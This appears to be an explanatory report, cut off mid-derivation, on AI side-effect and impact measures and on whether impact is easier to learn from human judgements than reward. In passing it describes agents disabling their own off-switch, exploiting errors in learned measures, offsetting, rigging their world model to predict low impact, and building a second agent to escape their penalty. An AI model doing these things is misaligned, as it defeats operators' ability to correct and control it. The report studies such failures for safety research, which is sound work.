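# Learning a measure of low impact from human data, and whether it is easier than learning human reward

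## The question and the terms it needs

An impact measure is a function that scores how much an AI system's actions change the world, compared with what would have happened otherwise. AI safety researchers want such measures because a system that pursues one goal can damage things the goal leaves out. The usual example, a cleaning robot and a vase, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Suppose the robot has to reach a spill on the far side of an office, and it can take a fast route that breaks a vase or a slower route around it. If its reward function, which scores how good an outcome is, counts only a clean floor and a short time, the robot takes the fast route. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the robot causes that isn't part of its task.

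The designer could add a fine for breaking the vase. But an office also has sockets to short-circuit and walls to scrape, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every such disruption in advance. A general penalty would cover them all at once. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

r − β · d

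where r is the reward for the task, d is the measured impact and β sets how much impact matters. Say the fast route takes 10 seconds and the slow one 14, each second costs a point, and d is 1 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise, charged once. The fast route scores −10 − β and the slow one −14, so the robot goes round whenever β is above 4. Unlike a constraint, which forbids an action whatever the task, a penalty still lets a robot break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette.

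The result then depends on the choice of d, which the laws of physics don't determine. Driving round the vase also moves dust and warms the air. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that every action or omission rearranges particles for the rest of time, so a useful measure has to pick out the changes that matter. The designer's description of the room also affects what counts as a change. A spinning fan can be described as unchanging or as constantly changing. Some researchers have written formulas for d that use no human data, and the alternative is to learn d from people.

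### What the function compares

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, put the question this way: can an agent infer an impact measure from human data, and "is this easier than inferring human reward?" They give the measure a definite type:

d : H × H → ℝ

Here H is the set of all finite sequences of observations, so d takes two observation histories and returns a real number. One history is what the agent observed, and the other is what it would have observed under the baseline. The baseline is the course of events against which impact is measured, such as the robot staying in its dock.

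Most earlier work defined impact over states, which are complete descriptions of the world, but a real robot has only its sensor readings. If the vase falls behind the robot while its camera points at the floor, the history with a broken vase may match the history with an intact one frame for frame, and no function of histories can score them differently. This limit applies to rewards as well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that where the agent sees only part of its environment, a learned reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations. Such a reward needs only one history, but d needs two, so anyone who judges the robot's impact has to see or imagine the second.

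The robot, too, has to predict how the afternoon would have gone if it had stayed in its dock, because once it has driven through the vase, no sensor can record that afternoon. While it is still choosing a route, it can't observe the result of that route either. It therefore needs a world model to predict both arguments of d. The model takes the history so far and a possible action and returns probabilities for the next observation.

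That model is imperfect, and its errors matter even if d is exactly right. Take β = 10 and suppose the fast route has a nine in ten chance of breaking the vase. Its expected score is −10 − 9 = −19, below the slow route's −14. If the robot's model puts the chance at three in ten, the robot computes −10 − 3 = −13 and takes the fast route. Naiff and Goel also worry that as the agent learns more about the world, its idea of low impact may drift away from the human one, and that an agent that can alter its own world model has an incentive to make it predict low impact.

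But a measure computed from what the agent could predict has the advantage of leaving out accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter votes differently and swings the result. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should not count as high impact, since many other trivial events could have had the same effect.

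### Three baselines

The second argument of d depends on which baseline the designer picks, and Naiff and Goel review three.

The simplest baseline is the initial state, which means comparing the room now with how it was when the robot started. But other people change the room too. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi irreversibly changes the world from its initial state, and in their experiments agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference. In the office, the same baseline would give the cleaning robot a reason to stop a colleague from throwing out the flowers.

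A designer can avoid that by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the robot isn't penalized for it. But a robot might be rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the robot, so rescuing it counts as a departure from the baseline, and the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour in simulation and named it offsetting.

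The remaining baseline is what would happen if the robot stopped acting from now on. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the robot stops, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. Most experiments use a version called stepwise inaction, which replaces only the latest action with doing nothing. To catch delayed effects, such as when a vase dropped from a window is still falling, the robot runs its world model forward from each alternative and compares the results.

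Even so, the agent may have no reason to prevent some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside and break it. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline includes the broken vase and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Under the never-acted baseline, the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

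So the agent should undo its own effects in the door example but not in the conveyor belt example. In a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) attributes the difference to the task, because saving the vase is the goal, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. She prefers to keep the baseline in which the agent never acted and give the task reward for as long as the vase is safe, so that the agent has no motive to put it back on the belt. This fix requires some knowledge of what the person who set the task wanted, so impact is not wholly separate from reward, even before anyone collects labels from people.

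A baseline describes what happens by default, which can be bad, rather than what should happen. Human raters may confuse the two. When asked how much the robot changed the office, one rater may compare it with the office that morning, and another with the office as a competent cleaner would have left it. Their answers can differ even if they care about the same things.

### Learning a reward from people

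Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human choices or behaviour. One source is demonstrations. For example, if a person crosses the office ten times and always walks round the vase, an algorithm searches for reward functions under which that path is best, given a model of how people plan. A reward function that penalises broken vases fits, but so does one that rewards walking near the window, if the window is on that side. Demonstrations also require somebody who can perform the task, which is a problem when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours.

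Comparisons ask less of people. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour. The contractor picked the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not be compared, in which case the pair was dropped from the data. To turn the choices into a reward function, the method assumes that each clip has a total reward R, the sum over its steps, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

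P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose a clip of the slow route has total reward 2 and a clip of the fast route has total reward 0.5. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, so the model predicts that a person prefers the slow route with probability 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because the formula depends only on the difference between them (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

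Learning runs the calculation backwards, from human choices to a reward function. The algorithm starts with a guess at the function and computes a loss of −ln P for each choice, where P is the probability it gave to that choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose the slow route and 1.70 if the person chose the fast one. The algorithm then adjusts the function to minimise the total loss. People also make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 82% to about 79%. *PrefMoE* (2026) still uses the basic formula to compare stretches of behaviour.

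The formula is not specific to reward. The same procedure fits an impact measure if d replaces R and the rater is asked which clip left the office more changed from how it would otherwise have been. Naiff and Goel suggest training on human ratings of impact. A fair test of their question can therefore keep the method fixed and vary only what the raters judge.

### Four meanings of "easier"

"Easier" could mean that a learner needs fewer human judgements. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, so 700 take between 35 minutes and an hour. To compare impact with reward, one would set a standard of success, such as the robot avoiding needless breakage in 95% of new rooms, and count the labels each approach needs to reach it. The count should also reflect reuse. Amodei and colleagues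 observe that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Using the same labels for two robots halves the number collected per robot.

"Easier" could also mean that people agree more. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label, can mislead on its own because raters sometimes agree by chance. If 90% of clips show nothing worth noticing, two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 85% on impact would then be poor, while 75% would be respectable on an evenly split question about value, where chance agreement is 50%. Naiff and Goel expect more agreement about impact than about value, and any test of that has to correct for chance.

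A measure of low impact might also be easier to learn in the sense that errors do less damage. A learned measure is misspecified if it differs from the true measure it should match. If it rates the slow route as too disruptive, the robot may lose some time or leave the floor dirty, but if it underrates the impact of breaking a vase, the robot can break one. Average error on a set of test clips does not capture this difference, because an agent that optimises against a learned function tends to find the places where the function is wrong in its favour. The relevant comparison is between the damage after the agent has acted on the measure and the damage from an equally imperfect reward function.

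Finally, a measure could be easier to learn because identifying it takes weaker assumptions. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Rewards are often not identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, however much data one collects. It also shows that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. Suppose a robot loses one point for each second of a detour, and the data leave open whether the penalty for breaking a vase is 5 points or 50. If the detour around the vase takes four seconds, the robot takes it under either penalty. If it takes twenty seconds, the ambiguity matters because the robot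 takes the detour only if the penalty is 50.

How much comparisons can reveal about a reward function depends on what one assumes about the people who make them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a favourable case in which people see everything that happens and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. Unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of each sequence up to an additive constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives counterexamples for short clips. If people judge a clip of one or two steps only by the reward inside it, two reward functions can produce identical preferences but have different optimal actions.

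An impact measure learned from comparisons has the same free constant. The constant cancels out if the designer applies the penalty once per route, but not if the designer forbids everything above a fixed level of impact. The designer can remove the constant with the mild assumption that a history exactly matching its baseline has zero impact. But this also requires the stronger assumption that all the raters had the designer's baseline in mind when they answered.

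## Measures of impact that use no human data

If d could be written as a formula, nobody would have to collect labels or worry about which baseline raters have in mind. Researchers have tried formulas that count features of the world, states the agent can still reach, or goals it could still achieve.

### A very long list of features

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by a huge number of coarse facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The positions of atoms aren't on the list, so two worlds that differ only in where the dust lies count as the same world. Let v be one complete set of values for all the features, and let X be the event that the AI is on. Then

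d = max over v of | P(v | X) − P(v | not X) |

The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the features. For example, the list might have a single feature, whether the vase is intact, and the robot might have a 90% chance of breaking it. The probability that the vase is intact is then 0.1 with the robot on and 1 with it off, so the difference is d = 0.9.

Armstrong and Levinstein want a list of millions or billions of features of the world. An AI that already controlled the world could set every feature to any value, so its impact has to show up in the list earlier, while it is still gathering power and can't avoid changing some of the features.

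But when the list of features is long, the maximum can be tiny even if the AI changes one feature a lot. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each as likely to be on as off. Every complete set of values then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI forces one feature to be on, half of the sets become impossible and the other half become twice as likely. Each probability changes by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so d is about 10⁻³⁰, even though the AI fully controls one feature. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work. Naiff and Goel restate the measure so that it compares the feature values themselves and takes the largest expected change.

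That version introduces a problem with units. Air pressure is about 100,000 pascals and the vase feature is 0 or 1, so a 1% change in pressure would count a thousand times as much as a broken vase. The designer has to rescale the features, and choosing the scales means deciding how much each feature matters.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure lost options instead. Write reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, it is simply the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

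d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state y in the set S.

In the vase example, suppose that γ = 1, the robot can be on the left or the right of the office, and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. In the baseline the vase is intact and the robot can reach all four states, since it could always break the vase later. The fast route breaks the vase, after which the robot can reach only two. Each lost state adds 1 to the sum, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. The slow route loses no states, so its d is 0. With the earlier times of 10 and 14 seconds, the fast route scores −10 − 0.5β and the slow one −14, so the robot goes round the vase when β is above 8.

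An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. The relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase, but by less each time. In an office with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so breaking k of them gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.001.

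Krakovna and colleagues tested the two measures in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path requires pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer path requires pushing it sideways to a spot where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both, and agents with that penalty took the short path. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one in nearly all runs. The exact formula is impractical beyond such small grids because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states.

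### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

A broken machine in a factory is bad for almost anyone who wants to make something there, whatever the product. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, build a measure on this observation and call it attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the agent never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect from state s if it started with action a, with later rewards discounted. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

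d(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The hope is that an agent which keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will also keep the right goal attainable, even though nobody has told it what the right goal is.

The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent's operators are about to switch it off, disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly every goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for doing so.

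Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals by giving each state a random value between 0 and 1, and tested agents in five small grids. Depending on the grid, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. With 30 random goals and a perfect model of the grid, the agent achieved the best possible outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed in the off-switch and conveyor-belt grids. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and expect that it would pass with their choices. In the crate grid, five random goals were enough. If the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, finding one that protects the crate would probably take an enormous number of random goals.

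If the penalty weight λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal square. Reaching it ends the episode, and after that the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward. The numerator then equals the denominator, so d is 1 and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

Turner had proposed the idea in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, with goals that score sequences of actions and observations instead of states. This version is the closest predecessor of Naiff and Goel's d. If h is the history so far, it compares what the agent could achieve after h followed by a with what it could achieve after h followed by ∅, two histories that differ only in the last action. Turner hoped for a formula strong enough to make even an intelligent agent with bad goals do only small bad things. But with ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ observation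 sequences of length 20, so no agent could learn a table of values for them. The 2019 experiments used goals over states, in grids small enough for a table.

### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Patterns can grow and collapse on their own, and the agent can disturb one just by walking up to it. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

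Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried this with a single auxiliary goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. They then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compressed each picture into one number and tried to rebuild the picture from it. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, without having chosen it for its meaning. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, whose weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

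The tasks were to build grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score was the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have arisen without the agent. The table compares the agent with one trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without any penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
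|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells, new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These are good results for a goal that nobody designed, but a cruder penalty sometimes did better. The researchers also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. It caused fewer side effects than their own agent on two of the four tasks, removing red cells and building among more green cells, though it earned less reward. In those levels almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the number of changed cells is close to the side effect score itself. In levels where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with the cruder penalty usually wandered about and earned no reward.

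The results also varied with the levels and settings. On other randomly generated levels of the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 27.8%. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small grids. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the picture, the penalty did little on most tasks but cut side effects by 48% where yellow cells appeared. With the final penalty weight well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most goals at once, so any one goal can represent the rest, but they did not test this directly.

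### Later tests

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty based on random goals can miss some damage. The agent has to reach a target in a small grid and can smash the vats that stand in its way. The penalty averages the losses over random goals and ignores the gains. In the simplest layout, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it. In a C-shaped layout, the penalty raised survival only from 49.9% to 66.6%.

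The researchers then put a trapped person in the vat. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat as a shortcut in 98.7% of episodes, which freed the person. With the penalty, it smashed the vat in only 0.3%. Smashing the vat counts as a loss, but leaving the person inside counts as no impact because they would have stayed trapped without the agent. Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate to 99.8% by adding a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated from its own experience of getting stuck in vats.

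Few studies test formal measures on agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects in evaluation rather than in training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. The penalty cut the harm rate among what the paper calls trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The designers had named the penalised harm in advance, so the penalty is closer to the fine for breaking a vase than to a general measure of impact.

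### Yellow lights, air currents and orbits

Armstrong came to think that no purely formal measure could work, including his own. He imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three of the outputs turn on a green, a red and a blue light, respectively. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which.

Consider a utility function that gives 100 points if a room has no yellow light during a given hour, and an astronomically large negative number if it has one. Under this function, a war is a low-impact outcome and the yellow light is a catastrophe. Armstrong agrees that the function is stupid, but it is mathematically possible, and ruling it out requires knowledge of what people care about.

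He makes the same point about vases. A robot that drives round the vase permanently alters the convection currents in the room, and there is no formula for deciding that vases count and air currents don't. The same problem affects relative reachability in the four-state office. If the description of the office also records whether the dust by the window still lies in its original pattern, there are eight states. The fast route breaks the vase, and the slow one passes the window and permanently scatters the dust. After either route the robot can still reach four of the eight states, so d is 0.5 for both, and the robot takes the fast route whatever the value of β.

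Naiff and Goel report another of Armstrong's examples, which suggests that describing the world only in terms of large objects would not avoid this problem. An AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human is a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure has to specify what is relevant to humans.

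Turner replied that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly, because a large change in utility is different from a large change in attainable utility. This distinction helps with some of the examples. If the agent can switch the yellow light off again, most goals about the room remain as attainable as before, while a nuclear war would make nearly all of them unattainable. Air currents are chaotic, so the agent could hardly have steered them into a chosen pattern, and a goal that depends on their exact shape is about equally hard to achieve whether or not the agent disturbs them.

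Averaging also limits the effect of any single goal. With 1,000 auxiliary goals, each scaled from 0 to 1, a goal that penalizes yellow lights can add at most 0.001 to the average change. Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested a variant of their measure that takes the largest change over a set of utility functions, so a single eccentric function could determine the result.

The reply is weaker for goals over histories, which are the kind that d would inherit. A goal that scores the whole history can permanently lower the agent's score because the yellow light was once on, even after the agent has switched it off. If many of the auxiliary goals are like that, averaging no longer protects the measure, so somebody has to choose which goals to include.

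Naiff and Goel also object that attainable utility conflates impact with utility. They point out that attainable utility and relative reachability both measure the agent's own abilities. A powerful enough agent could do great damage and still be able to achieve most of its goals, or could build a second agent whose abilities don't count towards the first agent's score.

### Where human judgement enters the formulas

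All of the formulas need some human input. For the feature list, people choose which features to include and how finely to divide their values. Armstrong and Levinstein leave out the AI's own electricity consumption because it would immediately reveal that the AI was on, but they would include a whole county's consumption if the AI's share is likely to be lost in the noise.

Relative reachability doesn't use a list of features, but it still depends on a list of states. It gave a sensible answer in the vase example because the description of the office included the vase and left out the dust. The formula also weights all states equally, and Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some far more than others. They suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback, by methods like those of Christiano and colleagues, which would make the measure partly learned.

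The penalty weight, β, also carries information about human preferences. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each grid and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance with a function that expressed what the designers really wanted, so they chose β using information about human preferences that the agent did not have.

Attainable utility preservation depends on human judgement in the choice of auxiliary goals and of what counts as doing nothing. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, and every other side effect looks small by comparison. Random goals reduce this human input but don't remove it, because they are random functions of a description that someone wrote. In SafeLife, the autoencoder learned from the rendered game screen, so only things that the game's designers had drawn could affect the auxiliary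 reward. Turner and colleagues expected a few goals related to the task to work better in partly observable worlds. They suggest training an agent first to handle vases and then to clean, and penalising later changes in its ability to do either, which relies on someone's judgement that vases matter.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running. This yields a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but the guarantee is only meaningful once someone has specified which outcomes are undesirable.

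Whether this is a defect depends on what the measure is for. In 2018 Turner wanted impact measures to be free of human values because he saw them as insurance in case value learning failed. If the measure relies on learned values, one mistake can defeat both safeguards. He has since withdrawn the list of criteria that included this requirement. Restricting the measure to what people can perceive would not safely remove the dependence on human values, since a room can fill with a poisonous gas that nobody notices.

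Krakovna thinks an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it needs less input about human preferences than learning those preferences in full. She and Armstrong discussed a robot that could kick over a bucket beside a pool. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, she would set a low penalty weight, and if the bucket's contents are precious, she would give more weight to the states in which they survive. She added that a learner might infer the weights from how people have already arranged the room, without explicit instructions. Armstrong replied that he fully agreed, since he had claimed only that a low-impact agent needs some human preferences, not all of them.

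## The argument that impact is easier to learn than reward

Naiff and Goel argue that the human preferences a low-impact agent needs may be easier to learn than a complete reward function. A complete reward function would already give every harmful side effect a suitable negative score, so an agent that had learned one would not need a separate impact measure. They use "impact value learning" for the part of value learning that low impact requires. They expect this part to be easier because the measure has to be accurate mainly where impact is low, overestimates only reduce performance, and loosely defined features are good enough. They also think people's judgements of impact are easier to combine than people's values.

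### What the smaller problem leaves out

A reward function doesn't literally contain d. Suppose the robot swaps every desk in the office for a different one that the staff like equally well. The reward doesn't change, but most people would call the change to the office large. Naiff and Goel mention a similar case, in which an AI restrains someone it believes might commit a crime. The value of doing so is debatable and perhaps slightly positive, but the impact is high, and they want the agent to hold back. So complete value learning would be enough for safe behaviour, while an impact measure is cruder and also rules out some good actions.

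The learner saves effort mainly because it doesn't have to learn whether a change is good or bad. If the robot replaces the roses with tulips, a reward function has to rank the two, but d only has to register that the flowers changed. However, d still has to reflect how much flowers matter compared with a scratch on the floor, because the designer sets a single β or limit for both. Since people can lose anything they value, d also has to cover roughly as many features as the reward function does.

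In a 2019 forum post, Armstrong argued that deciding what a low-impact AI should leave alone is "strictly easier" than defining a good utility function. People disagree hugely about morality, but he thinks that people of every political, moral and cultural persuasion would agree that the AI should avoid breaking vases and can ignore its effects on air currents. One notion of low impact can therefore fit many rival moralities, and the learner doesn't have to find out which is right. If, hypothetically, 1,000 equally likely moralities were divided evenly among ten notions of low impact, picking the right morality would take about 10 bits of information, while picking the right notion of low impact would take about 3.3.

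This seems right, but a problem can be easier than defining a good utility function and still be very hard. In the same post, Armstrong calls the choice of what matters much harder than the rest of the low-impact problem. He also describes an exception, a morality that discounts the future so steeply that any delay is intolerable. Under that morality, an AI that leaves the world alone would be doing something terrible. Armstrong's argument depends on people widely sharing a notion of low impact, but he gives no data on how widely they do.

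### Where the measure has to be accurate

Naiff and Goel write ε for the most impact that people will tolerate. The agent should stay where d is below ε, so the measure needs to be accurate mainly there. Above ε, it only has to be accurate enough to direct the agent back below ε. With ε = 0.5, a measure could score a broken vase at 1 and a burnt-down office at 3. The gap between those scores should be far larger, but the error does no harm if the limit rules out both outcomes.

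The agent, however, has only a learned measure, d̂, and is limited to plans that d̂ scores below ε. If d̂ gives the fire a score of 0.2, the fire counts as safe, even though its true impact is far above the tolerance. The learned measure therefore has to score every harmful plan at or above ε, including plans unlike anything in the training data. This is still less demanding than learning a full measure, because each plan needs only a yes or no instead of an accurate number. But underestimating the impact of any plan can matter.

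This example is original to this report and uses invented numbers. A planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. The learned measure blocks 98 of the harmful plans and wrongly blocks 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 10%. That leaves 8,912 plans, 2 of them harmful. An agent that picked one of these at random would pick a harmful plan about once in 4,500 tries, compared with once in 100 without the measure.

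But the agent picks the most valuable plan that the measure doesn't block, so the result depends on how the harmful plans rank by value. They may well rank high, because carelessness can often make a plan more valuable, as when the robot saves four seconds by driving through the vase. The table assumes that the harmful plans are spread at random through the given part of the ranking, and that the measure also blocks 10% of the harmless plans in that part.

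| Where the 100 harmful plans rank by value | Chance of a harmful choice without the measure | Plans left in that part of the ranking | Chance of a harmful choice with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere among the 10,000 | 1% | 2 harmful, 8,910 harmless | 0.02% |
| Among the top 1,000 | 10% | 2 harmful, 810 harmless | 0.25% |
| Among the top 200 | 50% | 2 harmful, 90 harmless | 2.2% |
| They are the top 100 | 100% | 2 harmful, none harmless | 100% |

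In the last row, the measure catches 98% of the harmful plans but does not make the choice any safer. This is more likely to happen when the planner searches for longer. If each harmful plan has a 2% chance of getting past the measure, the chance that at least one does is 18% when the planner considers 10 harmful plans, 87% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000.

A learned reward function with the same errors would do just as badly. Suppose it gives 98 of the harmful plans and 990 of the harmless ones a very negative score, and scores the rest by their usefulness. The agent then picks the same plan as before. So the tolerance argument favours impact only if training on impact labels misses fewer harms than training on the same number of reward labels, which would have to be tested by experiment.

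### Overestimates

With a hard limit, Naiff and Goel are nearly right that overestimating impact only reduces performance. In the calculation above, the measure has a 10% chance of blocking the best harmless plan, and the next best is then usually available. But blocking harmless plans also makes a harmful choice more likely, because fewer harmless plans are left to compete with the harmful ones. If the measure in the third row of the table blocked 90 of the 100 harmless plans at the top instead of 10, only 10 harmless plans and the 2 harmful ones would remain there, and the chance of a harmful choice would rise from 2.2% to 17%.

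With a weighted penalty, a single overestimate can cause harm. Suppose cleaning up the spill earns 22 points, which leaves 12 for the fast route and 8 for the slow one after the time cost, and β is 10. Under the correct measure, the fast route scores 2 and the slow one 8. If the measure wrongly gives the slow route an impact of 0.7, that route's score falls to 1, so the robot takes the fast route and breaks the vase. A hard limit of 0.5 would have blocked both routes and kept the robot in its dock.

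Research on reward errors gives the argument some support. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, a standard training method that gradually shifts probability towards outputs that score well. If an output's wrong reward is below the average reward at the start of training, the output generally gains no probability, so the error does little damage unless that output was the best one. Some errors help, because training can stall for a long time around mediocre outputs that the system already produces often, and scoring those too low steers it away from them. An overestimate of impact lowers the total score in the same way, so the result should carry over. But the proofs cover a simplified case with one input and exact gradients, and they concern how fast the true reward rises, not whether the system ever does something disastrous.

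Reward learners can also be cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model against a system that writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Training lowered the scores of the responses it kept relative to those of a reference system's responses, while a second term in the training objective kept the model consistent with the human comparisons. On a summarisation task, the share of responses that beat a human-written one rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes the learner exclude good policies.

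So reward learners can use the same asymmetry. Impact does have a natural fallback, because a history that matches the baseline has zero impact and should be acceptable under even a very cautious measure. Xu and colleagues had to supply a reference system as a fallback. But the impact fallback is only as good as its baseline, and doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a bend.

### The moon and other stand-ins

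Naiff and Goel write that the measure can also use loosely defined features. The designer can include a feature that people don't care about for its own sake if a large change in it always comes with a large change in something they do care about. In their example, the moon's disappearance would count as a high impact even for someone with no interest in the moon, because of its effects on things that person does care about.

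This condition ensures that a penalty for moving the moon applies only when something people care about changes. Safety requires the converse: whenever something people care about changes a lot, some feature in the measure must change too. Most disasters would not move the moon, and neither would breaking a vase, so a penalty for moving it would miss them.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to meet the converse condition with their very long list of features. To do something drastic, an AI would have to keep every feature near its expected value at once, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect this to get harder quickly as the list grows. The features don't have to be well defined. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the worlds with and without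 the AI could still be compared.

A long list of features helps less if the features tend to miss the same harms. If a harm has a one in two chance of leaving each feature unchanged, and the chances are independent, it leaves all 20 features in a list unchanged about once in a million cases. But if all 20 come from the same camera and the harm happens behind it, 20 features are no better than one. A capable agent could also send the expected signal down the wire while doing something else to the exchange.

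Still, loose features probably do less damage in an impact measure than in a reward function. An agent rewarded for a loose feature has a reason to push it to extremes, where its link to what people care about may break. An impact measure penalizes departures from the baseline, so the agent has a reason to keep the feature near the baseline, where designers are more likely to have seen the link hold. Nobody appears to have tested how large this advantage is with a learned measure.

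### A wrong measure under optimisation

Naiff and Goel ask how a misspecified measure behaves when a true one exists, and leave the question open. A line of algebra shows what the agent is doing:

r − β · d̂ = (r − β · d) + β · (d − d̂)

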